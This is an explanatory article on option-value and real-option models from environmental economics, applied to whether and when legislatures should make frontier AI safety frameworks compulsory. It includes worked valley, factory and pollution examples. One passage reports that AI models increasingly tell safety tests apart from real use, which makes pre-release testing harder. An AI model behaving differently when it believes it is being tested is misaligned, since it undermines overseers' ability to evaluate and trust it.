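# When to regulate under irreversibility: option-value models and frontier AI safety rules

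## The decision about when to turn AI safety practice into law

Option-value models are economic models of decisions that someone can postpone. Economists began building them in the 1970s for questions such as whether to flood a valley behind a dam. Flooding is irreversible, and a few more years of study might show what the valley was worth. The models apply when the decision-maker is unsure of the consequences, expects to know more later, and cannot fully reverse at least one of the choices. Regulation of a new technology often meets these conditions. A government that acts early may burden an industry over a danger that proves small, while one that waits may learn of the danger only after it has caused harm.

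Many companies that build the most capable AI systems already publish policies on how they test for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have begun to make parts of those policies compulsory, while others are still deciding whether and when to follow.

### Developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable", so they tend to use the amount of computing power spent on training. New York's statute covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*,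 an explainer from the insurance publisher IRMI.

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the time METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often cover the dangers of AI helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

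Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will take certain precautions. In version 2 of its framework, for example, OpenAI tests a model's biological capabilities against two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

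Other companies' frameworks resemble this one to varying degrees. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve texts:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
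| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A third of the frameworks lack a promise to stop developing a model, which is probably the most expensive commitment on the list. All of them include a procedure for rewriting the policy, and companies use it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. The thresholds are also less settled than their wording suggests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises companies for setting them ad hoc and with little justification, so that they differ between developers.

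### What codifying would change

To codify a voluntary practice is to make it a legal duty. A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes, and the main penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the voluntary nature of these frameworks may help, since companies can adapt quickly, but may also be a limitation. Codifying a practice limits the company's power to change it and adds a legal penalty for breaking it. In the European Union, the penalty can be a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the regulator can also ask a company to withdraw its model from the market.

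Laws can codify more or less of a safety framework. California's SB 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the developer still chooses its own thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act, regulates more of the content by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Illinois has added an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any American state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). So the answer to "should we codify safety frameworks?" depends on which part of the framework the speaker means.

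The decision also depends on how far companies already do what the law would require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. If they do follow them, the law adds a modest cost for them and mostly affects competitors who had promised less. The law costs the major companies more, and also achieves more, if their claim is false.

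As of December 2026, AI safety duties are in force in the EU and California. Providers of the most advanced models in the EU have had to assess and mitigate large-scale risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, while California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, although its framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Congress has passed no equivalent. At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026).

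### Now, later or never

A legislature can make a voluntary practice mandatory now, wait to see what happens before deciding, or leave the practice to companies permanently. Legislatures also combine these options. In 2026, Illinois voted for whistleblower protections starting in 2027 and audits starting in 2028, which gives it about eighteen months to amend the audit requirement before any developer has to comply.

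Cost-benefit analysis is the standard tool for judging a proposed rule. It compares a world with the rule to a world without it, estimating what the rule would cost and what harm it would prevent. Analysts multiply uncertain outcomes by their probability, so a 60% chance of a $200 million harm counts as an expected harm of $120 million. They also discount future amounts, because money in hand today can earn interest. At 5% a year, $100 due in two years is worth about $91 today. The discount factor, written β, is the present value of one unit of cost or benefit at the later date, here roughly 0.9.

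Net present value, or NPV, is expected benefits minus expected costs, with future amounts discounted. If a rule costs $100 million today and prevents that expected harm of $120 million two years from now, then:

NPV = 0.9 × 120 − 100 = 8

The result is positive, and the usual advice would be to adopt the rule.

But the NPV of 8 only shows that adopting the rule now is better than never adopting it. If the legislature could adopt the same rule in two years and still prevent the same harm, the delayed cost would be worth 90 today and the gain would be 108 − 90 = 18. Waiting would be better, purely because the cost comes later. If the harm might strike during those two years, however, waiting could forfeit the whole benefit. The NPV of adopting now is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether to wait.

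Careful analysts add a third column for "later", but even that column is misleading if the analyst treats the later decision as already made. In two years the legislature may know whether the danger is real, and if it isn't, the legislature can drop the idea and pay nothing. In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (1999), the economist Robert Pindyck argued on related grounds that the standard method can mislead when outcomes are uncertain, some effects are irreversible, and a government can delay the policy. He was writing about environmental damage, but rules for frontier AI meet all three conditions.

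### Uncertainty, learning and irreversibility

These words have ordinary meanings that are a little too loose for the models.

Uncertainty means that the decision-maker does not know which of several possible outcomes will occur. The models usually assume that the decision-maker can at least put probabilities on those outcomes, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI.

Learning means that information arrives before the later decision and changes the probabilities on which that decision is based. Time alone does not guarantee this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A legislature could wait two years and know little more than it did at the start. The information must also be able to change the decision. If a legislature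 would adopt an audit rule whatever the next round of tests showed, it gains nothing by waiting for the results.

A harm, an investment or a rule is irreversible if nobody can undo it later at a reasonable cost.

Only some of the costs of a rule are irreversible. A company can stop paying its compliance staff when the legislature repeals the rule, but it cannot recover the money it spent designing a testing programme to the rule's specifications. Economists call such spending a sunk cost. Repealing a rule therefore does not reverse all of its effects, so the option to repeal is only partly reassuring.

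The other is "catastrophic", which describes the size of a harm. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that California's law defines catastrophic risk by serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion. A cyberattack that wrecked $1 billion of equipment would meet that definition, but the owners could replace most of it within a few years. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) is irreversible even if no one ever misuses them, because nobody can recall the copies. An engineered pandemic would be both catastrophic and irreversible.

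A harm, however large, is a reason to regulate now only if a later rule would be less effective at preventing it. A smaller harm can be a reason to act at once if this is the last chance to prevent it.

### Two irreversibilities

A rule takes money and effort that cannot be recovered. Developers build procedures and hire auditors, regulators train staff, and some products reach the public later than they would have, or never. The rule may also outlast its usefulness, because people who have adapted to it come to rely on it. These are reasons to wait, since a legislature that waits can still adopt the rule later.

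Without a rule, AI may cause harm that nobody can undo, such as deaths or the spread of knowledge about how to make a weapon. Pindyck uses the term "sunk benefits" for lasting harm that a government can avoid only by acting now. These benefits count in favour of acting early, for the same reason that sunk costs count against it.

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Public argument about AI rules often mentions only one of these risks. Advocates of early rules point out that some harms are permanent, and opponents point out that regulation rarely goes away. Irreversibility cannot settle the matter, as each side assumes it does, because both acting and waiting can have effects that are hard to reverse.

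### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to regulate a technology is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has, or will have, those effects, and must still be able to change it. Early on, a technology is easy to change because few people depend on it, but its effects are least known. By the time the effects are clear, firms and habits have usually grown up around it. Evgeny Morozov, in a contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes Collingridge as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

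Frontier AI fits the control half of Collingridge's dilemma fairly well. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and a rule that would have inconvenienced a few laboratories in 2020 would now affect a large part of the economy. The knowledge half, which suggests that wide use eventually reveals what a technology does, fits less well. Wide use is likely to reveal everyday harms such as fraud, but a disaster might be the first clear evidence of rare and extreme ones.

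The dilemma explains why timing is hard but not when to act. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is sensible but doesn't help when every available decision is hard to correct in some respect. Option models can weigh adopting a rule now against waiting. The user puts numbers on the sunk cost of the rule, the size of the harm, the chance that the danger is real, the chance that the harm strikes before the later decision date, and how much the legislature will have learned by then. The model then calculates how probable the danger must be for adopting the rule now to be the better choice.

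For frontier AI, most of those numbers are guesses, and no model will improve them. The calculation still helps identify which guess a disagreement depends on. For example, two legislators may agree about what audits cost and how bad an engineered pandemic would be, and disagree only about whether one could happen before 2028.

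## Quasi-option value and real option value

The first option-value models were about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that in some important cases uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of developing a natural area, so an efficient policy would usually restrict development. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". Their work implies that starting an irreversible project today can be a mistake even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

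Cost-benefit analysts had usually replaced an uncertain future benefit with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, acknowledged that this may seem irrational but noted that generations of analysts, himself included, had done it. The average is a good summary for someone who must decide today and will never get another chance, but a poor one for someone who will soon know more and can still act on it.

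### One valley and three planners

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the argument in a two-period model. In the first period, a planner either develops a valley (x₁ = 1) or preserves it (x₁ = 0). If the planner preserves it, they choose again in the second period. Development cannot be undone, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Between the periods, the planner may learn the value of θ, which stands for whatever was uncertain. Total welfare is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ), the benefit of the first period plus the discounted benefit of the second.

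Suppose a planner knows that a dam would earn $10 million in the first period and $65 million in the second. Without a dam, the valley earns nothing in the first period. In the second it is worth either $10 million or $110 million, with equal odds, depending on whether biologists discover a useful plant there. A planner who waits can still build the dam at the start of the second period and earn the $65 million, but loses the first period's $10 million. All second-period amounts are present values.

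Building now is worth the same to every planner, since no later news can change anything:

V(1) = 10 + 65 = 75

The value of leaving the valley alone for now depends on what the planner expects to be able to do later. Traeger compares three possibilities.

A planner may believe that the choice is now or never. Leaving the valley alone today then means leaving it alone for good, and the value of doing so is the average of the two possible figures:

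Vⁿ(0) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 110 = 60

A planner may instead know that the dam can wait, but expect no news in the meantime. In the second period this planner would choose whichever course has the better average:

Vᵖ(0) = max(65, 60) = 65

Finally, a planner may expect to know by the second period whether the plant exists, and would then build only if it doesn't:

Vˡ(0) = ½ × max(65, 10) + ½ × max(65, 110) = ½ × 65 + ½ × 110 = 87.5

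The superscripts stand for "never", "postpone" and "learn". The formulas for postponing and learning use the same numbers. A planner who expects no news averages each option across the cases and then picks the larger average, while one who expects to learn picks the larger figure in each case and then averages.

Three differences between these totals matter:

NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0) = 75 − 60 = 15

Simple option value = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 65 − 60 = 5

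Quasi-option value = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 87.5 − 65 = 22.5

An analyst who considered only the NPV of 15 would recommend building the dam. What Traeger calls the simple option value is the gain from being able to build later, even without learning anything in the meantime. Quasi-option value is the gain from expecting to learn before the next decision, given that the planner has not yet committed. Neither can be negative, because the planner can ignore the option to build later or any new information.

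Together they add 27.5 to the value of leaving the valley alone, so building now is right only if

NPV > quasi-option value + simple option value

The planner should wait because 15 is less than 27.5. The rule is equivalent to comparing 75 with 87.5, with 60 subtracted from both.

If the biologists find nothing, the planner builds the dam a period late and gets 65 instead of 75, a loss of 10. If they find the plant, the planner keeps a valley worth 110 instead of building a dam worth 75, a gain of 35. Waiting therefore gains 12.5 on average, all of it from the chance of discovering that the dam would have been a mistake. Lowering the value of a valley without the plant doesn't strengthen the case for building now. If that valley were worth 0 instead of 10, the NPV would rise to 20, but waiting would still be better by 12.5.

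The probability that the plant exists, p, matters much more. An analyst who applies the usual test, comparing building now with never building, recommends the dam when 75 exceeds 10 + 100p, or when p is below 65%. Waiting and learning is worth 65 + 45p, which exceeds 75 when p is above about 22%. If p is between about 22% and 65%, building now passes the usual test but is worse than waiting.

The valley example favors waiting because nothing bad happens in the meantime and the biologists' work does not depend on the dam. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) describe as very important their assumption that what people learn does not depend on how much land they have developed. This seems reasonable for wild plants, but it is less reasonable for a technology whose effects people discover by using it.

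### The investor's version

Economists who study investment reached a similar idea in a different way. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared an investment opportunity to a financial call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. An owner who exercises the option gets the share but can no longer wait to see how the price changes before deciding. A firm that builds a factory also gives up the chance to wait, if it cannot recover its money when the market turns out badly.

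Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* gives the example of a factory that makes one widget a year and costs $1,600 to build. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there for good. If interest is 10%, the expected income from building now has a present value of $2,200, so the NPV is $600. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price has risen, and its NPV that year would be $1,700. Since the chance of a rise is one half, waiting has an expected NPV of $773 today. So the firm should wait, and being able to wait is worth $773 − $600 = $173.

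The $173 is the factory's real option value: the gain from being free to decide now or later with learning, compared with having to decide now or never. For the valley the same calculation gives

Real option value = max(75, 87.5) − max(75, 60) = 87.5 − 75 = 12.5

The valley therefore has a quasi-option value of 22.5 and a real option value of 12.5, and both figures are correct because they measure different things. Quasi-option value is the difference in expected payoff between two planners who have both left the valley alone, one expecting news and the other not. Real option value is the difference between the best a flexible planner can do and the best a now-or-never planner can do, which is to build the dam and collect 75. The 12.5 is already net of the income lost by waiting.

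The factory example involves irreversible spending and the valley example involves an irreversible loss of nature. The arithmetic is the same for both, so economists can apply option models to the sunk cost of a regulation as well as to the harm it prevents. Pindyck's model of regulatory timing includes both.

### What each value implies for the decision

The two values call for different decision rules, and mixing up the rules produces wrong answers. In the table, only the dam's first-period earnings vary. A negative figure might mean that construction disrupts farming downstream. In every row the quasi-option value is 22.5 and the simple option value is 5, so their sum is 27.5.

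| Dam's first-period earnings | Value of building now | NPV | Real option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 55 | −5 | 27.5 | Wait |
| 10 | 75 | 15 | 12.5 | Wait |
| 20 | 85 | 25 | 2.5 | Wait |
| 30 | 95 | 35 | 0 | Build now |

A planner who uses real option value needs only its sign. If it is positive, the planner should wait. If it is zero, the planner should build if the NPV is positive and drop the project if the NPV is negative.

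A planner should build now only if the dam's NPV exceeds the sum of its quasi-option value and simple option value. When the dam earns 20 in the first period, its NPV of 25 is larger than the quasi-option value of 22.5, so a planner who compared only those two would build. But building now is worth 85 and waiting is worth 87.5. When the dam earns 30, the planner should build at once, even though the quasi-option value is still 22.5, because the gain from building now outweighs the gain from learning. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that a government should wait, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

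*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) translates both concepts into the language of option pricing. Its main complaint against quasi-option value is that it leaves out this year's payoff. The widget factory's quasi-option value is $227, and it would still be $227 if this year's widget sold for twice as much. The paper recommends using real option value because quasi-option value is misleading on its own and, once corrected, leads to the same decision.

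Traeger agrees that real option value is the simpler decision rule, but he also points out that quasi-option value together with simple option value shows where the gain from waiting comes from. This is useful in an argument about whether to delay a regulation. Someone who doubts that two more years of testing will reveal anything is disputing the 22.5, while someone who thinks the rule would be just as useful two years later is talking about a different number.

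The length of the wait also matters. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal odds, so its NPV is 1. A planner who waits to learn the return will invest only if it is 4, so the expected value of waiting is ½ × 3 = 1.5, multiplied by the discount factor β. Waiting is better if 1.5β exceeds 1, so β must be above two thirds. At an interest rate of 5% a year, that allows a wait of about eight years. If the answer will take longer to arrive, the planner should go ahead now.

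### A dispute about whether the two are the same

In a 1997 paper, published in a journal in 2000, Fisher claimed that quasi-option value and real option value are formally equivalent. He hoped this would let environmental economists borrow results from the much larger literature on investment and finance. He made the appealing argument that being able to postpone a project is valuable only because one learns by waiting, and that the information is valuable only because one can postpone the project.

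The error is a cancellation near the end of the proof. Fisher wrote the real option value as the maximum a planner can get with learning minus the maximum without it, and then cancelled the terms common to both. In the valley, this amounts to subtracting 65 from 87.5. The cancellation is valid only if a planner who expects no news would also wait. Here that planner would build at once, because building is worth 75 and waiting is worth 65, so the correct subtraction is 87.5 − 75.

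Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that the claim of equivalence was wrong. The real option value is the sum of the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from delay itself, regardless of uncertainty. For the valley, the quasi-option value is 22.5 and delay itself changes the value by 65 − 75 = −10, so the real option value is 12.5. Fisher conceded the point in 2005.

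Fisher was partly right, though. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that the equivalence can hold if a planner who expects no news would wait, which Mensink and Requate had missed, but fails if that planner would invest immediately, which Fisher had missed. In the top row of the table, the planner would wait even without news, but whether the two values are equal still depends on what one compares waiting with. A planner who expects no news but can still build later has 65, so the gain from learning is 22.5, exactly the quasi-option value. A planner who must choose now or never has 60, so the gain is 27.5.

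Both rules, properly applied, recommend the same choice in every row, so the dispute does not affect what the planner should do. But it matters to anyone who reads a figure labelled "option value" in a policy document and wants to know what to compare it with.

### A conditional value of information

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) worked out how quasi-option value relates to the value of information, which is how much better someone expects to do with the information than without it, choosing the best action in each case. A planner who expects news about the valley does best by waiting, with an expected payoff of 87.5, while one who expects no news does best by building now, with an expected payoff of 75. The information is therefore worth 12.5.

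Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information. It measures what the news is worth to a planner who has already decided to leave the valley alone for now. Here it is 22.5, which is more than the unconditional value of 12.5 because part of the benefit only makes up for the 10 the planner loses by not building. Fisher and Hanemann proved that quasi-option value is never smaller than the unconditional value of information. The news is worth nothing to a planner who has already built the dam, because there is nothing left to decide.

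The distinction matters in practice. Suppose the planner will build the dam today unless somebody pays the biologists to survey the valley. The survey is then worth at most 12.5. A planner who paid 20 for it because the quasi-option value was 22.5 would have done better to build the dam without the survey.

The 2015 finance paper claims that Hanemann got this relationship wrong, because real option value can exceed quasi-option value. In the top row of the table, real option value is 27.5 and quasi-option value is 22.5. But the extra 5 is the simple option value, which a planner gets without learning anything, so it isn't a value of information and Hanemann's result still holds.

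Fisher and Hanemann also estimated quasi-option value in a partly realistic case. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of maize in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco. Farmers must replant ordinary maize every year, so a perennial variety could save them a lot of money. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the area would yield any benefit, and a 90% chance that developing it would. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, and development was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. They admitted to "cheating", because botanists had already discovered the plant.

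### When development is a matter of degree

The planner in the valley can only build or not build. Fisher and Hanemann reached the same all-or-nothing choice by assuming that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so that if developing one hectare is worthwhile, developing all of them is. Most real decisions allow intermediate options.

Suppose the valley consists of a hundred plots that have the same future prospects and differ only in what they would earn in the first period. A planner who expects to learn should develop now only the plots whose first-period earnings, scaled up to the whole valley, would exceed 22.5. A planner who can postpone but expects no news should develop every plot that would earn anything in that period. Expecting to learn therefore leaves more of the valley untouched. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) derived a similar result in *The Economic Theory of Nature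 Preservation*, where the best fraction of an area to preserve is larger if the passage of time brings information.

The plots in this example do not affect each other, which simplifies the decision. In a real valley, the useful plant might survive if a fifth of the land were left alone, and preserving the rest would then add little. The planner would need to know the value of preserving one more plot, so a single option value for the whole valley would not be enough to decide how much to develop. Hanemann noted that some of his conclusions need modifying when the choice is continuous, and under some conditions the prospect of better information can even justify developing more.

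### An older idea with a similar name

Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" because "option value" already referred to another concept, which Burton Weisbrod had introduced in 1964. Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) describes Weisbrod's concept as the value, beyond the expected value of using something, that people place on keeping it available when they are unsure whether they will want it.

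Suppose someone has an even chance of one day wanting to visit a national park and would get $100 of enjoyment from the visit. The expected value is $50. If this person would pay $56 today to guarantee that the park stays open, Weisbrod's option value is the additional $6. It resembles an insurance premium and comes from risk aversion, which means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. It can also be negative, depending on the person's preferences.

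The visitor in this example does not need to learn anything or make a second decision. Quasi-option value requires both, but it does not require risk aversion. The planner in the valley valued an even chance of 10 or 110 at exactly 60 and still did better by waiting. A government can therefore have a reason to delay even if it is not risk-averse, and risk aversion alone does not create an option value.

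### Official use

Governments have taken up the idea but seldom put numbers on it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains the argument with a forest that a government can either preserve or convert to farmland. It notes that global warming is a harder case, because damage builds up while governments wait for better science. It also warns analysts against listing quasi-option value as a benefit of the forest, alongside timber and wildlife, because it is the gain from making the decision in a better way. A planner who already knows the best sequence of decisions doesn't need to calculate it.

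The chapter's terminology is less reliable. The OECD first distinguishes quasi-option value from real option value but ends by treating them as the same. Its formula for quasi-option value is the value of waiting minus the larger of the value of developing now and the value of preserving permanently. For the valley, that is 87.5 − 75 = 12.5, which is the real option value. An official who compared this figure with the NPV of 15 would wrongly conclude that the dam should go ahead.

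There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but affected the result much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents wanted for giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These estimates differ widely and come from different decisions and methods, so they offer little guidance about the likely size of the effect for any other policy.

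In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether a government agency must calculate option value. The Department of the Interior sells oil companies the right to drill offshore under five-year programmes, and by law it must choose the timing that best meets national energy needs. An Oregon non-profit challenged the 2012–2017 programme, which included fifteen possible sales. It argued that, given this legal duty, the department had acted irrationally by not putting a number on the value of waiting.

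Its lawyer, Michael Livermore, had developed part of the argument himself. Livermore (2013) criticised the department for treating drilling as a now-or-never choice, which he thought led it to extract oil too early and to cause environmental damage that society would be better off without.

The judges denied the petition, although they accepted the economic argument for waiting. They wrote that drilling technology improves and people come to understand the damage from fossil fuels better, so there is a "tangible present economic benefit to delaying the decision". A footnote explained why economists call such opportunities real options. The department had considered the value of delay qualitatively, and partly for that reason had scheduled the sales in two Arctic seas late in the programme. The court held that this was enough, because methods for calculating the value were not yet well established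 for offshore leasing. Nobody had produced such a calculation for the environmental side of oil drilling, and one would have required forecasts of future technology, energy sources and environmental harm. The court quoted Livermore's article to show how much data this would take.

The court called its holding "a narrow one" and added that if the methods had been well established, ignoring them might have been irrational. One of the three judges dissented, but only because he thought the non-profit had no right to sue. *Offshore drilling*, Livermore's article in The Conversation, presents the ruling as a rejection of the "now-or-never fallacy". That fairly describes the court's reasoning, although the department won and did not have to calculate anything. The decision concerns only what an agency must do under one statute and places no duty on a legislature deciding when to pass a law.

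Congress has since removed much of the department's choice about when to lease. In July 2025 it ordered the department to hold at least thirty more lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico by 2040 (*Healthy Gulf v. United States Department of the Interior*, D.C. Circuit, 2025). The department must hold at least two every year from 2026 to 2039, regardless of what it might learn by waiting.

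## Sunk costs of a rule against irreversible harm

In the valley example, only the dam was irreversible, but a regulation involves both sunk costs and sunk benefits. The standard models for weighing these against each other come from Pindyck's papers of 2000 and 2002, in which a government decides when, if ever, to impose a costly rule on polluters.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) sets out in full the simplest version of the model, which has only two decision dates, today and ten years from now. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant every year. It builds up, as carbon dioxide does in the air, and 2% of the stock decays each year. Every ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. A rule could end the emissions permanently at a sunk cost (K) of $2 billion, and the interest rate is 4%.

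### A rule that can wait ten years

A ton emitted today does $20 of damage in the first year and a little less in every later year, as it decays. With interest at 4% and decay at 2%, the present value of all that damage is 20 / (0.04 + 0.02), or about $333. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage, and an endless run of such years has a present value of $2.5 billion ($100 million divided by 0.04). The rule would prevent all of it, so

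NPV = 2.5 − 2 = $0.5 billion

Suppose that in ten years the damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30 a year, with equal odds. The average is still $20, so the NPV stays the same. But a government that waits until then will know the figure before it decides. Each dollar of annual damage per ton adds $125 million to the rule's benefits, so the benefits cover the rule's cost once damage reaches $16. The government would adopt the rule at $30 and drop it at $10.

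Acting now means paying $2 billion today. A government that waits pays only if damage rises to $30, and it pays ten years later, when a dollar is worth about 67 cents in today's money (β = 0.670). Pindyck calls the expected saving the opportunity cost of acting now:

Opportunity cost = 2 − ½ × 0.670 × 2 = $1.330 billion

Waiting also does harm, and Pindyck calls the value of avoiding it the opportunity benefit of acting now. Part of it is the ten extra years of pollution, which cost 2.5 × (1 − 0.670) = $0.824 billion, counting the damage that this pollution goes on doing afterwards. The rest comes from the case in which damage falls to $10. The government then decides against the rule and emissions continue indefinitely, doing harm worth $1.25 billion at the ten-year mark. That case has a probability of one half, so

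Opportunity benefit = 0.824 + ½ × 0.670 × 1.25 = $1.243 billion

The opportunity cost is larger by $87 million, so the government should wait, even though the rule passes the usual test by $500 million. The decision rule from the valley example gives the same answer, because waiting is worth $587 million and the NPV is only $500 million. About $335 million of the value of waiting is simple option value, and the rest is quasi-option value.

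Pindyck chose the ten-year delay arbitrarily, and the result depends heavily on it. If the news arrived after two years, waiting would be better by about $308 million. If it took longer than about fourteen years, the government should act at once.

### Slower decay and wider uncertainty

The decay rate measures how reversible the harm is. If the pollutant vanished almost immediately, the opportunity benefit of acting now would shrink to nothing. If it decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, each ton stays around about twice as long, and the benefit of acting now rises above the cost. The cost doesn't change, because it depends only on K, the interest rate and the odds of needing the rule. Pindyck also varied the uncertainty, replacing $10 and $30 with $0 and $40.

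| Decay per year | Damage per ton after ten years | Opportunity cost ($bn) | Opportunity benefit ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait |

With damage of $10 or $30, the two sides balance at a decay rate of about 1.6%. With damage of $0 or $40, waiting is clearly better at both decay rates because the second part of the opportunity benefit disappears. If the pollutant turns out to be harmless, a government that waited and then dropped the rule has lost nothing by letting emissions continue.

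The chance of $40 damage doesn't reduce the value of waiting. Pindyck explains this with a "good news principle", adapted from the "bad news principle" that Ben Bernanke described for business investment in 1983. If damage turns out to be high, a government that acted early already has the rule, and a government that waited now adopts it. Waiting has allowed ten more years of pollution, but the expected damage from that depends only on the average. The two governments end up in permanently different positions only if damage turns out to be low, because the first has then spent $2 billion on a rule it didn't need. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much regret the government avoids if damage turns out to be low.

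The principle holds only when the average stays the same. Suppose the high figure is $50 instead of $30 while the low figure stays at $10. The average in ten years is now $30, the ten years of extra pollution become more expensive, and the opportunity benefit rises from $1.243 billion to about $1.547 billion. The government should then act now, because the worse outcome has raised the expected harm.

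For a legislature considering compulsory audits of AI developers, good news would be evidence that the audits are unnecessary. Someone who wants to wait should be able to describe that evidence and give some reason to think it could arrive. The claim that the danger may be much worse than people think is a reason to act now only if it raises the expected harm, which requires that the chance of a milder danger hasn't grown to match.

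Whether to act now or wait can also depend on how large a cut is worthwhile. Pindyck considers a government that can choose how far to cut emissions, where the first ton costs $4,000 to eliminate and each further ton costs more. If it acted now, it would cut emissions by about a third and gain $234 million. Waiting is better by $68 million, because the government can then cut by about 70% if damage proves high and by just over 1% if it proves low. When the first ton costs only $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million. Larger cuts are then worthwhile whether damage proves high or low, so acting now prevents more lasting harm at a lower cost per ton.

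### Waiting for a threshold

Because governments can usually act on any date, Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* lets the government adopt the rule at any time and lets damage per ton change continuously. Damage starts at $20 and has no trend, but it moves up or down by around 20% in a typical year, so its volatility, σ, is 0.2. The government knows today's damage but not next year's.

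The regulator's best strategy is to pick a trigger level of damage and adopt the rule when damage first reaches it. A higher trigger means a larger net benefit on the day of adoption, because the rule then prevents more harm. It also means a longer wait and a greater chance that damage never reaches the trigger. The third column of this table discounts the net benefit for both.

| Trigger (damage per ton) | Net benefit on adoption ($bn) | Discount for delay and for never adopting | Value today ($bn) |
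|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (act now) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $25 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| $32 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| $40 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $50 | 4.25 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

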